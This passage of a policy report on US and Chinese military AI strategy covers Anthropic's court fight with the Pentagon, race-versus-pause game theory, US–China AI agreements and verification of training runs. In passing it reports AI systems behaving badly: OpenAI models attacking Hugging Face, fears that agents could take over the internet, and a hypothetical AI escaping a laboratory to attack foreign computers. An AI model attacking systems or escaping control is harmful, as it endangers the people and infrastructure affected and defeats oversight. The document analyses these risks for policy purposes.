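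The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on government purchasing. It ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September, and the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, the defence news site DefenseScoop reported (Vincent, 2026). The court had still not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was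 likely.

The government has a reasonable case for insisting on its terms. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to their limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but a supplier the military relies on should not keep control over lawful uses. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but much weaker reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the armed forces.

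American companies have refused the Pentagon before with milder consequences. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after staff protested, and four years later it won a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract. Anthropic lost its military business, but its total revenue grew quickly and it sold shares to the public in November. Lin's orders probably helped, since Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, was that bringing back all the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have been able to refuse. Nobody has yet tested in court whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to drop its limits.

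### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | Companies build models mostly for civilian customers, and the Pentagon chooses among them | The Communist Party sets national goals and PLA units post requests, but the leading models also come from companies with mostly civilian customers |
| Who owns the technology | Private companies own the models and most of the computers | Private companies own the leading models, while state-owned firms win most of the value of published AI contracts |
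| Whether a firm can decline | Yes, and it can sue, but the department may exclude it | The law makes refusal difficult, and the PLA can use open-weight models without asking |
| How fast tools reach units | The target is 30 days after a model's public release | Many projects allow three to six months, and nobody outside knows how many reach units |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Investors pay for products that nobody buys, and taxpayers for purchases that do not work | The state bears more of the cost through its own firms and investment funds, though private suppliers can lose money too |

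The American government is moving closer to the Chinese model of ownership. The 2027 request includes $1 billion for a fund that would take stakes in companies working on technologies such as AI hardware, and $20 billion to support loans to businesses that matter to defence. If those borrowers fail, taxpayers will share the losses.

A company's right to refuse the military remains the largest difference between the two countries. Anthropic took the US government to court and won one of its two cases, while no Chinese developer is known to have challenged the PLA in this way. But refusing gave Anthropic no control over how American forces used AI, because other companies were willing to supply them.

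### Whether a commercial lead becomes military power

Hegseth's strategy assumes that America's lead in commercial AI can strengthen its armed forces. The Iran war of 2026 offers some support for this. A senior official said in court filings that Maven, running a government version of xAI's Grok, supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. The figure shows that American forces used a commercial model in a large operation, but not how many targets were correct or how many they would have hit without the model.

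Much of the advantage of commercial AI can disappear before a model reaches its users. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. But the department was already training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so access may vary between units.

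The American lead in models is short enough for such delays to matter. Suppose American models are three months ahead of Chinese ones, but American units wait eight months for a new model while Chinese units wait three. The Chinese units would then be using models as good as those American companies had six months earlier, while the American units would be using models from eight months earlier. The American units would be two months behind despite their country's lead.

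Data and training could restore the American advantage. Hegseth points to two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations, which the PLA cannot match. But much of this data comes from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan and would be of limited use for finding submarines near Taiwan. Training and organisation matter as well. In 1940 France had tanks as good as many of Germany's, but Germany had trained its crews to fight in large formations and coordinate by radio.

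Supporters of the strategy can reply that these are reasons to hurry, since the official's complaints were about missing tools, which the memo orders the department to supply. They can also point out that America could run many more copies of a model in a war.

The department could test this directly in exercises by giving similar units the newest models, year-old models or none, and comparing how quickly and accurately they found targets. Its figures on AI use may be less useful. Hegseth wants to fund projects partly according to how much people use them, and one official told Vincent that staff could not bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. Such a rule would increase use whether or not the work improved.

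### Whether each strategy confirms the other's fears

Each government can point to the other's conduct as evidence that civilian AI is a military threat. American officials cite military-civil fusion when they restrict chip sales to Chinese companies. Chinese officials can cite Hegseth's plan to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in AI, and his threat to compel a company that wanted to limit how its model was used in war. If Beijing concludes that every large American data centre could serve the Pentagon, it has more reason to open its own companies' work to the PLA.

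A security dilemma is worst when neither side can tell whether the other is preparing to attack or to defend. This is a particular problem with AI, because the same model can plan a strike or a hospital's supplies, and an inspector outside a data centre cannot tell which it is doing. Drones are a little easier to judge, since the $14.4 billion for stopping them threatens China less than the purchase of attack drones does.

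The timing only partly supports the idea that the two strategies drive each other. China made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, more than ten years before Hegseth's memo. The PLA's requests for AI to track submarines and satellites suggest a response to American forces but not to American AI. The Biden administration started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones, to offset China's advantage in numbers, but in its 2027 request the department cites the lessons of recent wars as its reason for buying small drones. Both countries might therefore buy many of the same weapons even if neither feared the other's AI.

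Skeptics of the security dilemma explanation can also argue that the United States and China understand each other well enough. In a security dilemma, both sides mainly want to be safe, and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. But China has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons to prevent that. If this conflict drives the military build-up, American restraint on AI would do little to reassure China and could make an attack more tempting. The argument is weaker for civilian companies, because treating all of them as military assets does little to protect Taiwan.

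The PLA's published requests could help settle this. If requests for defences against drone swarms rose suddenly after the American budget request of April 2026, without a similar rise in other AI requests, that would suggest a direct response. Researchers could look for the same pattern in American budgets after new Chinese weapons appear. They would have to allow for the wars in Ukraine and Iran, which taught both armed forces about drones at the same time.

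### Haste, reliability and dependence

Replicator, the American drone programme, struggled to meet its targets for getting drones to units and had a string of test failures, according to DroneXL (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced it, would receive about 240 times its previous budget in a single year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate warning that the Pentagon is combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons faster than its directive on such weapons anticipated.

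The department's arguments against Anthropic add to the concern. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The OpenAI and xAI models that replaced Claude in Maven are black boxes too. If unpredictability is a reason to keep one model away from military systems, it is also a reason to test the others thoroughly, which takes time that the strategy is meant to save.

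Hegseth answers that units find faults sooner when they use a system in the field, and that developers can then fix them within days. This makes sense for a cheap drone, since a few crashes in training cost little and show engineers what to change. It makes less sense for software that recommends targets, because a wrong recommendation may kill civilians and officers may not discover the mistake until long afterwards, if ever. However, if tired officers choose wrong targets more often than the software does, waiting for a better model could also lead to deaths.

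In its haste, the department had also become dependent on one supplier. Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely solely on one model, regardless of what had happened with Anthropic. In early March officials had allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and slightly more than six months later about 90% of the work had moved to other models. Michael, whose own memo had justified the move, said it had "been great" and that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both.

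The department now wants several models and systems with interchangeable parts, which should make the next change easier. But two of its other rules could reduce its choice of suppliers. Few companies can deliver a frontier model within 30 days of release, and the demand for "any lawful use" excludes companies that want to keep limits on how their models are used. Having several models gives little protection if they all run on Nvidia's chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

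Public figures on how often autonomous weapons and targeting software fail in tests would show whether speed is making them less reliable, especially if the department reported results from before and after it relaxed its rules. Some figures would have to stay secret, but inspectors working for Congress could still check them. To measure its dependence on one company's model, the department could withdraw the model without warning during a large exercise and record how long units took to work normally again.

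## Whether the two rivals could slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. President Trump replied the next day that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Whether America could slow down without losing its lead depends largely on whether China would slow down too.

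### The dispute of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his call. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger, and he proposed three steps:

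1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

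Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted about 1,337 employees of AI companies who had asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Trump accepted that some rules might be needed but blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also wanted some safety measures, as long as America kept its edge over China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow development. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

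In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to want independent evaluators.

America's lead of about three months limits how far its companies could slow down alone. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would be gone in six months, and the slowdown would have gained only three months for safety research. Chinese companies might also slow down a little, since some learn from the outputs of American models. But gaining a year or two would probably require an agreement with Beijing. Fudan University researchers similarly conclude from an Anthropic report on a possible pause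 that laboratories in several countries would have to stop at the same time, with effective verification.

Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, but those controls may make Beijing less willing to agree.

### When holding back serves a country's own interest

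Critics of a pause argue that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true only if the countries consider losing control of AI a fairly small loss compared with the benefits of winning.

Their model has two countries, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A country that pauses gives up speed for complete safety, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. There are three possible outcomes for a country:

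- It wins safely, which is worth 1.
- Its rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.
- Someone loses control, which costs both countries *C*.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. An American who thought a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction would therefore set *C* at 0.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable countries with *W* = 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82%. The table's figures are what a country can expect on average.

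| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Stable result | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |

When *C* is below about 1.6, only racing is stable. At 1, for example, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28, although both would get 0.50 by pausing. Only pausing is stable when *C* is above about 8.9, and at 10 each country does better by pausing whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country does best by copying its rival, so trust matters. With *C* at 4, a country does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than a 31% chance that its rival will pause. With *C* at 2, that threshold rises to 79%.

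A clear American lead would change these thresholds. Suppose America would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. America would then pause whatever China did once *C* passed about 1.4, but China would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6, because American caution would give it a chance to catch up. So a longer lead could make America more willing to pause and China less willing. A smaller prize for winning would make both countries more willing. If *W* fell to 0.7 between equal rivals, a mutual pause would become possible at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

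Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. That evidence is weak for Trump and Xi, the two leaders who matter most. Trump has revoked Biden's AI rules, and his remarks in Ireland suggest that he sees little danger. The *Qiushi* essay suggests more concern in Beijing, but we can't tell from it what Xi would give up. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

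The model's assumption that a pause removes all the danger makes pausing look better than it otherwise would. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, the model also leaves out how rivals respond to each other over time.

### How two developers might pace each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. The level of AI that safety research can handle, called the safety threshold, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only while the best model is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold does.

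In an invented example, safety advances at half of full speed. A firm's own progress at full speed adds 40 percentage points to its annual profit growth, and its rival's subtracts 20. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both slow to match safety, so slowing down together lowers each firm's growth by 10 points. A firm that slows down alone loses 20 points, because its rival is still advancing at full speed.

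These two costs determine what the firms do. If being above the threshold carries a constant disaster risk of less than 10% a year, they race. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on how it expects the other to respond. Above 20%, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

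Whether the firms can slow down also depends on where they start. If they are level and slightly above the threshold, they can stop and wait for safety research to catch up, but if they are too far above it, waiting is no longer worthwhile and they keep racing. A cautious leader lets its rival draw level before the two pace themselves together. Washington would find that hard to accept, because Trump and Amodei both want to keep the American lead.

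Cooperation is harder when rivals can hide their progress. If a firm can work on a model for some time before its rival sees it, it can promise to slow down, race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. The table continues the example, assuming that firms discount future profits by 30% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay before detection at which pacing can last |
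|---|---|
| Below 10% | None, because the firms race anyway |
| 10.5% | About 3 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for evaluators who work inside companies and report on unreleased models. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei says the White House Accord encourages similar steps at other companies. Evaluators would help the two countries slow down together only if Beijing trusted their reports and Chinese laboratories admitted evaluators whom Washington trusted.

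The paper is about firms, and a footnote says only that its results "might also apply" to the United States and China. A government would lose more than future profits in a disaster, which should favour pacing, but it may also fear being dominated by its rival. Nobody can measure the safety threshold, so two governments could promise to stay below it and still disagree about whether they had already crossed it.

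### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Officials had discussed AI at trade talks a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, both governments published lists of what they had agreed, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

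The American and Chinese texts nearly match on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and this time their governments gave different accounts. Catherine Thorbecke reported that December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written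 statement released after the talks included this.

| Subject | What officials said | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Both governments announced them in September | Matching published texts |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September | Matching published texts, which do not define an incident |
| Military crisis communication | The two militaries would conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | A stated intention in China's list |
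| Guardrails | Trump said in November that some were needed | No published list of guardrails |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said in November that the leaders had agreed | Nothing in the statements released after the talks |

None of the published commitments would slow AI development, but the channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, an early call could keep Beijing from treating the incident as an attack by the American government. However, the September texts do not require either side to call.

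Bessent's account, if accurate, goes further than the commitment of November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Military decisions made with AI also include choosing targets for conventional weapons, which both armed forces want to do faster. The word "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to approving a plan that machines then carry out.

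The events fit the middle case in both models better than either extreme. Both governments see enough danger to discuss it, but neither has shown that it trusts the other enough to give anything up.

### What inspectors could check

Governments can observe the physical parts of AI fairly well. Satellite images can show large data centres under construction, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factories. The blog Continuations proposes a limit on new computing capacity, arguing that self-improving AI needs so much of it that even a coarse agreement would delay such AI significantly.

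Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. From outside, a data centre training a new model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Smuggled chips and chips rented in third countries are even harder to inspect. Someone can also copy a finished model's files and carry them away.

In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs:

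1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on.
3. The developer keeps records of how it trained the model.
4. Inspectors take snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the records account for them.

Chinese and American companies would both worry that inspectors might steal their methods. Washington would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips, and Beijing would want similar access to American data centres.

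The size of a training run largely determines how easy it is to hide. About 32,000 H200 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Including cooling and other equipment, they would need roughly 45 megawatts, or about 0.2% of the data centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues estimate China has. A run ten times as large would need about 2% of that capacity and be much harder to hide.

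Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a 45-megawatt site could train a model that would need a 360-megawatt site today. A treaty would have to cut its limit to an eighth in that time to keep the same effect, and AI that helped with research could make the limit outdated sooner. Hardware limits would still slow that research, because developers need chips to test new algorithms.

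### Whether a pause would reward cheating

Opponents of a pause argue that the country that kept its word would lose to the one that cheated. Roussel and colleagues' figures show why this worries governments. When *C* is 1, a country that pauses while its rival races can expect only 0.06, the worst result in that column. Opponents can also cite the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

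Continuations replies that Washington and Moscow did not trust each other during the Cold War either. They still limited nuclear missiles, at first by counting launchers from satellites. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also placed inspectors at a missile plant in each country. These precedents support verified limits much better than promises. But a missile stays roughly as powerful as it was when inspectors counted it, whereas a chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve.

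A pause can also survive some cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country that cheats gains only the difference between its own speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, secretly working at full speed for three months gives it a six-week lead. America could also resume with far more computing power than a hidden Chinese site would have. China has less protection if America cheats, so it would have good reason to demand strict inspections or looser export controls.

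This reply is much weaker if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. If capability doubled every month at full speed, a six-week lead would make the cheat's AI almost three times as capable as its rival's. A government that thought the danger small would also have little reason to keep its promise once it saw a chance to gain such a lead. Some writers cited by Fudenberg and Koh would deter cheating by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. That threat could keep a pause in place, but a false alarm might then start a war.

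An agreement would be easiest to keep if it began while dangerous systems still needed very large data centres. Governments would be more willing to sign after conclusive proof of danger, but by then the systems might be easier to hide.

### Steps that would show real restraint

A government shows restraint when it gives up something it could have had and lets its rival verify that it has done so. Talks and speeches do not meet that test, and neither does a delay caused by a shortage of chips or money. If Moonshot releases models less often after losing its rented chips, for example, that will not show that China has slowed down on purpose. Withholding a model from the public is also weak evidence of restraint if the company keeps using it to build the next one.

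An early test is whether either government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own laboratories before journalists find out. The two governments could also publish a joint text saying which military decisions a person must approve. Observers could then check whether the armed forces were following it by looking for changes in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and in the PLA's requests to suppliers.

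For AI development itself, the two governments could start by telling each other about their largest training runs in advance and letting inspectors visit one data centre in each country. These steps would not slow development, but they would show whether inspectors could do their work without stealing secrets. Later, the clearest sign of restraint would be for a leading company in each country to postpone a larger training run that it had the chips and money to carry out, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips were doing other work.
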